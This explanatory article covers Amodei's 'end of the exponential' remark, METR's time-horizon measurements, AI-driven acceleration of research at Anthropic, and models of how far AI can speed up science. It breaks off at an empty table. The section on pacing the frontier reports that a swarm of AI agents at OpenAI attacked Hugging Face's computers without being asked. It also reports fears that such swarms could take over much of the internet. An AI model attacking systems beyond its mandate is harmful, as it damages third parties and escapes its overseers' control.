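# The "end of the exponential" in AI, and whether more capable AI is enough to solve the remaining problems of science

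## What does "near the end of the exponential" mean?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used the phrase "near the end of the exponential" in February 2026 to describe the state of artificial intelligence. Anthropic makes the Claude family of large language models, which are programs that developers train first on very large amounts of text and then on tasks with a goal. People use them to write software, analyse documents and do other computer work. Amodei meant that such systems were close to matching human experts at almost all intellectual work. Out of context, the phrase suggests nearly the opposite, that progress in AI is about to end.

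A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same factor over equal periods of time. If it doubles every four months, it is eight times as large after one year and 512 times as large after three. Each doubling adds as much as was already there, so the last stretch tends to seem abrupt to anyone who watches the level and ignores the rate.

### The interview of February 2026

The phrase comes from Dario Amodei's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, published on February 13, 2026. Patel began by asking what had changed most in the three years since they last talked. Amodei answered that the technology had advanced roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two. Models had gone from the level of a bright school pupil to that of a bright college student and were starting to do doctoral and professional work, and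 they were further ahead in programming. He was surprised that so few people had noticed, and found it "absolutely wild" that people inside and outside the industry were still arguing over the same old political issues.

A ladder from pupil to professional has no unit, so it cannot be exponential in the strict sense. Behind it stands an argument about inputs, which Amodei wrote down in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It holds that clever new methods matter little and that a few plain things matter a great deal: raw computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, and an objective that still gives a useful signal as the system grows. (Two more items on his list concern numerical stability.) He told Patel that reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, now follows the same pattern as the earlier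 training on text. Performance is log-linear in the amount of training. In symbols, a score S depends on training effort C roughly as

S = a + b log C.

On a score of this sort, each tenfold increase in training effort adds the same number of points. If training effort triples every year, which is Amodei's rough figure for the growth of the industry's computing power, the score rises by b log 3 a year. Computing power and spending then grow exponentially while the score grows linearly. Whether ability grows exponentially depends on how it is measured.

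Patel then asked why Amodei thought a human-like system was one year away and not ten, since somebody could accept that AI has made steady progress since 2012 and still expect such a system only in 2035. Amodei answered with a forecast for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning many copies of an AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can operate a computer as an office worker does. He split the forecast into a weaker claim and a stronger one.

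The weaker claim is that the country of geniuses will exist within ten years, which he gave a 90% chance. About half of the remaining 10% accounts for outside shocks, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories. The other half accounts for his one doubt about the technology itself, which concerns tasks whose results are hard to verify. The stronger claim is that it will take only one to two years, "maybe more like one to three". He called this a hunch and "more like a 50/50 thing".

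These numbers are imprecise. Later in the same conversation he raised the ten-year figure to 95% or 99%, and spoke of "very high conviction" that the technology would arrive within a few years, which is hard to reconcile with roughly even odds on three years. The numbers express one well-placed person's confidence, and he described no forecasting model behind them. They also sounded more certain when reported. Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial podría cambiar tu empleo en solo tres años* (2026), published a day later, opened by stating that such systems are only one or two years away, and attached "a small uncertainty" to the one-to-three-year guess.

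Amodei was firm that the country of geniuses did not yet exist. Patel mentioned people who say that we are "basically at AGI" (artificial general intelligence, an AI with the full range of human mental abilities) and that only slow adoption hides it. Amodei disagreed, saying that everyone in Washington would know if the country of geniuses existed.

### Three readings of the phrase

"The end of the exponential" can mean that AI reaches expert level, that its progress slows, or that it runs out of useful problems to solve.

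By the "end", Amodei meant expert level. He used the phrase straight after describing AI's progress from pupil to professional, and this meaning fits what he had written a month before. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warned that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power", and Semafor highlighted the essay's forecast that AI would soon be "better than humans at essentially everything." The "end" is the top of a scale of human ability that runs from pupil to student to professional, and a model reaches it by matching the best people in a field. But nothing in the argument about computing power implies that progress stops there, and the definition of the country of geniuses allows for systems above human level.

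Amodei cannot have meant that a slowdown was near, though the phrase is naturally read that way. Exponential growth in the real world usually levels off at a ceiling, producing an S-shaped logistic curve. Amodei expects spending on models to level off too, but only after the country of geniuses has arrived. Computing power cannot keep tripling every year in an economy that, on his own optimistic forecast, would grow by 10 to 20% a year. When it reaches that limit, he told Patel, companies would spend about as much on each new model as on the one before.

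Progress could also stall earlier, as people at Anthropic admit. The Decoder's *Anthropic President Daniela Amodei says "the exponential continues until it doesn't"* reports her as saying that colleagues thought every year that the pace could not last and were wrong each time, and that the company might be wrong in the other direction next time. This is a reason to doubt Dario Amodei's forecast, but it does not change what the forecast means.

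AI could match human experts and still have useful problems to work on, because the open problems of a science are the ones its experts have not solved. Amodei called the arrival of the country of geniuses "the starting gun" for curing diseases, with the time needed to cure them still unknown.

### Two curves: capability and diffusion

Capability gains are improvements in what AI systems can do, and diffusion is the spread of a technology into use. Amodei told Patel that he sees one fast exponential in capability and another in diffusion that follows from it. He described this diffusion as faster than that of any earlier technology but "not infinitely fast".

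His main evidence for the speed of diffusion is Anthropic's own revenue. By his account, it grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024, and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Tenfold growth in a year means doubling about every 3.6 months. One company's sales are a limited measure of diffusion through a whole economy. He also guessed that the growth would slow somewhat during 2026.

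To illustrate the limits, he pointed to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A lone developer can start using it at once. In a large company, lawyers have to review it, someone has to settle the security permissions, and an executive who does not follow AI closely has to understand why it is worth $50 million. The executive then has to explain that to people two levels down, who must work out how to bring it to 3,000 programmers. He said big firms were adopting the tool much faster than they usually adopt anything, but were still many months behind the start-ups.

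Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse for models that cannot do the job. He argued that employers already go to great trouble to hire people, and pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages. An AI should be far easier to hire, because it can read a company's entire message history in minutes, its copies can share what they know, and there is no risk of a bad hire when every copy comes from a model the firm has already vetted. If firms still prefer people, it is more likely that the model lacks something. This is a good argument about the systems of early 2026, which Amodei agreed were not yet the country of geniuses, but a weaker one about how quickly firms would adopt a system that lacked nothing. Adoption figures alone will not settle the dispute, because either a flawed product or a slow buyer could explain slow uptake.

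Software shows how large the gap between an AI capability and its effect can be. Amodei had predicted that AI would soon write 90% of the lines of code, and this came true at Anthropic, but he told Patel it was "a very weak criterion". The next milestones are writing all of the lines, then doing 90% of complete engineering tasks (including testing, setting up machines and writing memos), then doing all of those tasks. A large fall in the demand for engineers would come only well after that. Amodei guessed that coding models gave an overall speed-up of 15 to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. Patel brought up a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but got about 20% less done. Amodei replied that the gain within Anthropic was unambiguous, because a company under that much commercial pressure has no time to fool itself. He may be right, but the developers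 in the study had also felt sure that AI was making them more productive.

Amodei estimated that the lag between the first "country of geniuses" and trillions of dollars in revenue could be one or two years, or possibly even five. He therefore limits how much computing power Anthropic buys. The company would go bankrupt if it committed to $1 trillion a year of computing power for the end of 2027 and revenue then grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold. Patel found this caution odd for someone who believes such AI is imminent. Amodei explained that he is more certain about AI's capabilities than about customer demand, but he also considered the possibility that the "country of geniuses" arrives in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027, which is uncertainty about capability.

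### How the same growth became a reason to slow down

In February Amodei complained that nobody was paying attention, and by June 2026 he had turned that complaint into an argument about government. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that if the scaling laws (the regularities that link computing power to performance) held "for only a year or two longer", the country of geniuses would probably follow. That timeframe falls within the one he had given Patel. He also described the laws as predicting an exponential increase in capability with computing power, which is looser than the log-linear relation in the interview. He argued that AI could go from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses in the several years that the US Congress can take to pass a law.

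This mismatch led Amodei to make two proposals, one to tighten regulation and one to loosen it. He feared that laws on AI itself would come too late to address the dangers, so he asked for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block their release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. In the fields that AI speeds up, he feared that existing rules would hold back the benefits, with new drug approval as his main example.

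In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, in an incident at OpenAI, Anthropic's chief rival, a swarm of AI agents had attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. He feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian states. He thought that even "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian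 Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026), he wanted the time for work that included aligning models with human values, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them.

That same weekend, Amodei said in a CBS News interview, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, that the exponential curve was getting steeper and that this was "a warning sign that we need to slow down". So whatever "near the end" meant in February, seven months later he did not think the curve was flattening.

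In his latest essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI was surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain", but he did not say that the country of geniuses had arrived. He still considered a halt infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic had nonetheless delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and would try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wanted the law to require a longer wait, which Mynavi News (2026), in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, gave as about 60 to 90 days after any large jump in capability, with the authorities able to extend it. He has a commercial interest in all of these statements. Karpf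 (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion market as it prepared to sell shares, and the November essay came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut.

The autumn essays make the curve harder to interpret later. If companies do slow down, by agreement or under a law, capability could level off for a while without having reached a technical limit.

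### Three kinds of scientific problem

The two-curve picture was made for products. It treats everything other than capability as diffusion, including procurement, permissions and habit. This is too coarse for science, because someone has to find out whether a good idea is true before getting people to use it. Most clinical trials fail because the drug does not work, as Patel observed when he and Amodei discussed cures, and faster procurement would not change that.

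A problem's bottleneck is the step that limits the pace of the whole process, so speeding up the other steps helps little. Amodei has said that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", which Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, took as a reminder that even a superintelligent AI could not get around the bottlenecks of the physical world. Scientific problems fall roughly into three groups according to their bottleneck.

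Some problems need only proof or computation, such as a conjecture in number theory or the search for a faster algorithm. The information needed to solve them is already available, and only thought or computing time is lacking, so more capable AI helps with them directly.

Other problems face an empirical bottleneck, meaning that they need new measurements. The decisive data may not exist yet on whether a molecule damages the liver after five years of daily use, or on what dark matter consists of. A better reasoner might choose a cleverer experiment or need fewer of them. But if the existing evidence fits several answers equally well, someone has to collect more, and work with cells, patients and telescopes takes time that better reasoning can't eliminate.

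Other problems remain unsolved until somebody approves, funds or adopts a result. Amodei gives the example of polio. A vaccine has existed for more than 50 years, but health workers are still trying to reach the last places where the disease survives. He considers this the hardest case and expects most diffusion to be easier. Similarly, a cheap old drug that might treat a second disease can go untested if no company would earn enough from it to pay for the trial. These institutional bottlenecks come from rules, budgets, incentives and who has the authority to decide.

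Most large problems belong to all three groups in turn. The search for a new medicine may begin as a computing problem, when a model proposes a molecule, then require measurements in animals and people, and then depend on a regulator, a manufacturer and a health service. The boundaries between the groups can also move. If a simulation becomes accurate enough to replace an animal test and the regulator accepts it, part of a measurement problem becomes a computing problem.

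## What is growing exponentially, and is the growth ending?

The money and computing power that companies put into AI are growing exponentially. The best-known evidence that the resulting abilities are also growing exponentially is a single chart of the length of the programming tasks that models can complete.

### Exponential inputs and straight-line scores

Revenue is easy to measure, and it helps to pay for the computing power. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd (2026), founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, added up the revenue of the leading AI companies except for Google's Gemini. He found that the total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and, at an annualised rate, eightfold in 2026 up to when he wrote. That is faster than exponential growth, but much of the acceleration comes from the changing mix of companies. OpenAI's revenue had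 been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic becomes a larger share of the total, overall growth moves towards tenfold even if neither company speeds up.

Test scores behave differently because of the log-linear relation that Amodei described to Patel. Suppose that one unit of effort gives a score of 50 and each tenfold increase adds 10 points. A score of 60 then takes 10 units, 70 takes 100 and 80 takes 1,000, so steady gains need exponentially growing effort. If effort grows by the same amount each year, from one unit to two, three and four, the yearly gains shrink from 3 points to 1.8 and then 1.2. Better training methods can offset this by getting more from each unit. Without them, the score would flatten once effort stopped growing exponentially, even if developers hit no technical barrier.

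The evidence for this relation is weaker for reinforcement learning than for the earlier training on text. Patel objected that no scaling law for reinforcement learning was publicly known. Amodei replied that other companies had published log-linear results for mathematics contests. He added that Anthropic saw the same pattern across a wide variety of tasks, a claim outsiders cannot check.

The Epoch Capabilities Index also rises in a straight line, and has gained about 15 points a year since 2024. The research group Epoch AI compiles it by combining many tests into one number, using item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. A point has no natural meaning, but the technology writer Ramez Naam gives a rough conversion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where about five points corresponded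 to one doubling of the length of task that a model completes with 80% success. At that rate, linear growth of 15 points a year would mean exponential growth in task length, with a doubling every four months.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The hours come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley non-profit that tests advanced models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

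METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. METR then gives the same tasks to a model, usually six times each, and a program scores the results. Staff check suspicious runs for cheating.

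For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success p to the human time t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

The number α reflects the model's ability, and β reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At p = 1/2 the left side is zero, so the time horizon h satisfies log₂ h = α/β. Adding 1 to α/β doubles the horizon, so a steady gain in ability produces exponential growth in hours.

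A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work unattended. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

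The human completion times that METR uses also need careful interpretation, because the people it hires have never seen the task before. METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who knew the project would need less time.

### Four doubling times

METR published its first series in March 2025 and revised it in January 2026, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The revised series (METR, 2026) put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4 (March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so its later figures for recent models are somewhat lower.

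The horizon's estimated doubling time depends on the starting point. The last column of the table shows how long Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon would be after one year at each rate.

| Basis | Doubling time | Growth in a year | 320 minutes after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| Rounded figure common in 2026 | about 4 months | 8-fold | 43 hours |
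| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 92 hours |

The fastest rate is based on the fewest models and is partly due to the change of tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. With the new tasks, the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which steepened the line between them. METR thought the new tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The estimates for individual models are also uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, and the top of that range is more than double the central estimate.

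Each doubling of the time horizon may also not represent the same gain in ability. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, letting difficulty vary freely with human time instead. They found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, so the 89-day figure, which is based on growth since 2024, may be partly due to starting in this easier range.

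Nguyen and Fithian said explicitly that their reanalysis did not challenge the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's underlying ability without converting it into minutes, the points lay almost exactly on METR's own after rescaling. But they cautioned that if someone builds much longer tasks, difficulty might rise steeply with length or hardly at all, so nobody can assume that a doubling will mean what it means now.

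### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Exponential growth that will run into a limit looks unlimited at first. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 initially grows almost the same way as one that starts at 1 and keeps doubling.

| Doubling periods | Exponential | Logistic with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
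| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |

The two curves differ by about a tenth after seven doubling periods and by a factor of two after ten. The time horizon doubled about six and a half times from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, and the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 is 2.3 times the central estimate. An error that large on one model could hide the difference between the curves even after ten doublings. Several models in a row falling below the exponential trend would be better evidence of a slowdown than a single model would.

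In an appendix to its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR wrote that without evidence that the time horizon was levelling off, it was "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau." METR chose the exponential because it fitted well with only two parameters, and a more flexible curve might fit noise in a dozen data points. The same reasoning allows for faster-than-exponential growth. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) considered it a good argument that an AI with the full range of human abilities would have an infinite time horizon, since no task would be too long for it. To reach that point, AI time horizons would have to start growing faster than exponentially.

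Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that a plateau fits the data just as well. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models up to November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on June 6, 2025, already in the past. The logistic curve's average squared error was about 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

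That comparison favours the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues partly acknowledged. Their curve has an extra parameter, and they fitted it by minimising errors in the task lengths themselves, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithms of those lengths. A 30-minute miss on a recent model counts heavily under the first method and lightly under the second, and the comparison judged both curves by the first.

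Later models are also evidence against the simple S-curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. In METR's older series, the leading models of spring and summer 2025 had horizons of around 100 minutes, so an inflection point then would put the ceiling near three and a half hours. Opus 4.5 came out at 289 minutes (almost five hours) in that series, although with a very wide interval. Naam reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours at 80% success in spring 2026, and a model's 50% horizon is always longer than its 80% horizon.

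Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It treats a system's ability as the product of two technologies, the base model and the training that teaches it to reason step by step before answering. Each follows its own S-curve. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. In their fit, base models passed their inflection point that November, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. They also proved that a product of staggered S-curves can grow roughly exponentially at first, at a rate that falls as each component levels off, and then flatten once the last one has. Growth would continue only if another advance as important as reasoning came along, and they left it to others to judge whether one would.

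This second forecast diverges from METR's exponential only after about July 2026, so the relevant evidence is recent. METR updated its chart on November 20 with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. That counts against an early plateau, but four or five months is a short time in which to detect a slowdown, for the reason shown in the table above.

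### Models are outgrowing the tests

Most tests report the percentage of questions a model gets right, so scores cannot exceed 100%. Amodei told Patel that scores on OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, had risen from perhaps 15% to between 65 and 70% in 15 months. Those scores must level off soon, even if models keep improving. METR designed its time horizon to avoid this limit, since tasks can always be made longer.

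In practice, somebody has to write the longer tasks and find out how long people need for them. METR's January suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. The longest tasks take about 30 hours. When a model completes nearly all of a suite, the point where the fitted curve falls to 50% depends on a few long tasks, so one faulty task or poor estimate of the human time can change the result a lot. On May 8, 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. This limit of the test isn't evidence that the models have stopped improving, but it made the chart least precise just when people most wanted to use it to see whether growth was slowing or accelerating.

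A model can also outgrow a test without being an expert. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear criteria that a program can check, and involve no interaction with other people, whereas most human projects that last months require collaboration. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

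Data from inside AI companies suggest how much this matters. In September 2026, OpenAI published figures on how often its models complete real research tasks of different lengths, and it updated them in November. Google DeepMind released a similar chart. From these, Naam calculated that Google's models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes, and OpenAI's on tasks of about 16 minutes. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Converting Epoch index scores into METR's units gives task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

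Part of this gap comes from METR's choice of people to time. Naam notes that a specialist may finish the same tasks up to ten times as fast, which would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. If the gap stayed constant, it would only delay the forecasts, by about 20 months, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings at four months each. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening. By his account, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. Four months at one company is thin evidence, and researchers who trust a model more may give it harder work of the same length, which would hide some of its improvement. Still, these are among the few public figures on the work that AI companies most want to automate, and the horizon they give for that work is far below the one on METR's chart.

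### Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI that helps build better AI could keep an exponential going after its other causes weaken, or make it steeper. In February, Amodei put the gain from coding models at 15 to 20% and expected it to build on itself, perhaps reaching 25% and then 40%. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about how people used its models. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and cited its own earlier finding that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated.

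In its public risk report of August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold. A private version was less definite, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but also considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated from one of the main indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that these models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

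The fullest outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5 after 11 weeks with the company's internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main figures. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch index, and since October 2025 its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. Human researchers still directed the work and used the models mainly as assistants.

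If AI accounts for more than half of a rise from 1 to 1.9, it adds more than 45% to the earlier pace, well above Amodei's February guess. But his guess was an impression of overall productivity, while METR's figure is the slope of a test index.

Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, but progress on the index had only about doubled. Either people overrate their own gains, as the developers in the earlier productivity study did, or most of an individual's gain does not carry over to the finished model.

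The cause of the acceleration is still disputed. Naam accepts that Anthropic sped up but says much of the gain came from catching up with the leading companies. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute does not fully rebut their explanation, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

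A one-off jump could also produce a similar picture. Zvi, who treats METR's findings as grave news in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone fit a single step up at Claude Mythos, with the same pace before and after. The only evidence against that reading comes from the unreleased models that METR saw. Rising 1.9 times as fast on the index means a steeper straight line, which would cut a four-month doubling time to about two months if Naam's conversion still held. Runaway growth would require the line to keep getting steeper. METR did report that AI's contribution was growing over time and that it saw no significant bottleneck ahead.

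Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had cut most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR also said that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts, saying that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced his statement, in which he agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. For now, it is reasonable to believe that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but the "twice as fast" estimate rests largely on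 unpublished data from one company.

McCandlish also noted METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the November 20 update, may help explain why, because METR had added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer at once. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and may take years to confirm.

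## How much can faster thinking speed up science?

Scientists spend part of their time thinking and part waiting for cells to grow, a machine to become free or a committee to reply. An AI that matched the best experts and worked much faster would shorten the thinking. The overall speedup would depend on what share of the time goes into thinking, and on whether better thinking can also reduce the waiting.

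### The compressed century

The best-known optimistic estimate comes from Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which predicted in October 2024 that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Those five to ten years begin when the "country of geniuses" arrives, which he pictured as millions of copies of one model, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thought building hardware and running experiments would take too long for even this to transform the world within days, but he found it equally implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little.

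To find a position in between, Amodei borrowed the economic concept of the marginal return to labour, which is the extra output from one more worker when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring pilots. He proposed asking, in the same way, how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

Amodei listed five limits on how much faster thinking can speed up science. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals develop at their own pace and many experiments have to follow one another. The second is missing data. Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and Amodei doubted that superintelligence would help them much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Third, some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Even a very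 powerful AI could forecast the motion of three bodies under each other's gravity only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. Fourth, human constraints such as clinical trial laws and people's unwillingness to change their habits slow progress. Fifth, physical laws can't be broken. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

He still arrived at a tenfold speed-up because he guessed that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. He thought these discoveries were mostly tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing, better microscopes and the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that more talented researchers could make them at ten times the present rate or more. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck.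 Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. Successful projects often began as cheap side projects. He also thought that most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

Amodei was open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although 1,000 years in ten would be the same average rate. Researchers have to repeat experiments and redesign instruments a certain number of times to learn what they cannot deduce, and one year is too short for that, however many projects run at once.

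The evidence for high returns to intelligence is suggestive at best. People who make several discoveries may also have the best laboratories and the most money. Nobody keeps a list of the equally promising clues that led nowhere, which makes it easy to see the 25-year delay as a failure of imagination in hindsight. Amodei also assumed that the rest of medicine mostly follows from the big discoveries, although he says CRISPR has needed constant improvement to make it safe enough for people. He called his predictions guesses and hoped that experts in each field would write a better version.

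### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) used an explicit model to argue that AI would probably bring a century of technological progress, across all fields together, in less than ten years. They estimated that the cognitive work AI systems can do was growing about 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year. Once AI's capacity for cognitive work matches that of human researchers, total research effort would therefore grow far faster than before.

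More effort does not produce proportionally more progress. Researchers duplicate each other's work, and they make the easy discoveries first. If A is the level of technology and S the research effort, the model is

growth rate of A = α S^λ A^(−β),

with λ = 0.75 for duplication and β = 2.4 for the growing difficulty of new ideas. The constant α only sets the scale. To make progress ten times as fast, effort must first jump by a factor of 21.5, because 21.5^0.75 is about 10. It must then grow by 40% a year to offset the growing difficulty. After ten years it has risen about 620-fold. In their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade, and the model gives more than 300 years of progress.

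The model so far includes only the thinking part of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse accepted that laboratories, equipment and slow experiments would increasingly hold progress back, but they did not think this would change the conclusion. They argued that AI could do the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing the most useful experiments and analysing the results, and that companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories. AI researchers could also train in ways that would take a human more than a lifetime, and combine expertise from many fields.

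They also pointed out that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could advance fast enough for the decade to count as a century of progress even if medicine and particle physics stood still. This makes their claim easier to defend but less relevant to anyone waiting for a cure.

### What the slow part does to the fast part

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it gets faster. If a share p of the time goes into the part that speeds up, and that part becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes

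S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast.

A hypothetical project takes 12 years, four of thinking and eight of physical work, so p, the share of time spent thinking, is one third. Thinking ten times as fast cuts the four years to about five months and saves 3.6 years. The project now takes 8.4 years, a speed-up of 1.43. Thinking a hundred times as fast saves only about four more months. With infinitely fast thinking, the project still takes eight years, a speed-up of 1.5. Doubling the speed of the physical work alone would also cut the project to eight years.

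Under Amdahl's law, faster thinking alone can make a project ten times faster only if thinking takes up more than 90% of the project's time. Few laboratory projects are like that. But Amodei's tenfold estimate is about the number of discoveries per year, not the length of any one project, so the law does not directly refute it. The law also assumes that better thinking does not change the amount of physical work.

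### How far can thinking replace physical work?

Economists use a more general formula that drops this assumption. Let C be the amount of cognitive work and P the amount of physical work, both equal to 1 today. Research output is then

Y = (aC^ρ + (1 − a)P^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where a is the weight of thinking and ρ (rho) describes how easily one kind of work can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, output depends entirely on whichever is scarcer. At ρ = −1, with P unchanged, the formula turns into Amdahl's law, with a in place of p and C in place of s.

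The table shows output when thinking and physical work have equal weight and only thinking increases.

| ρ | Ten times the thinking | A thousand times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
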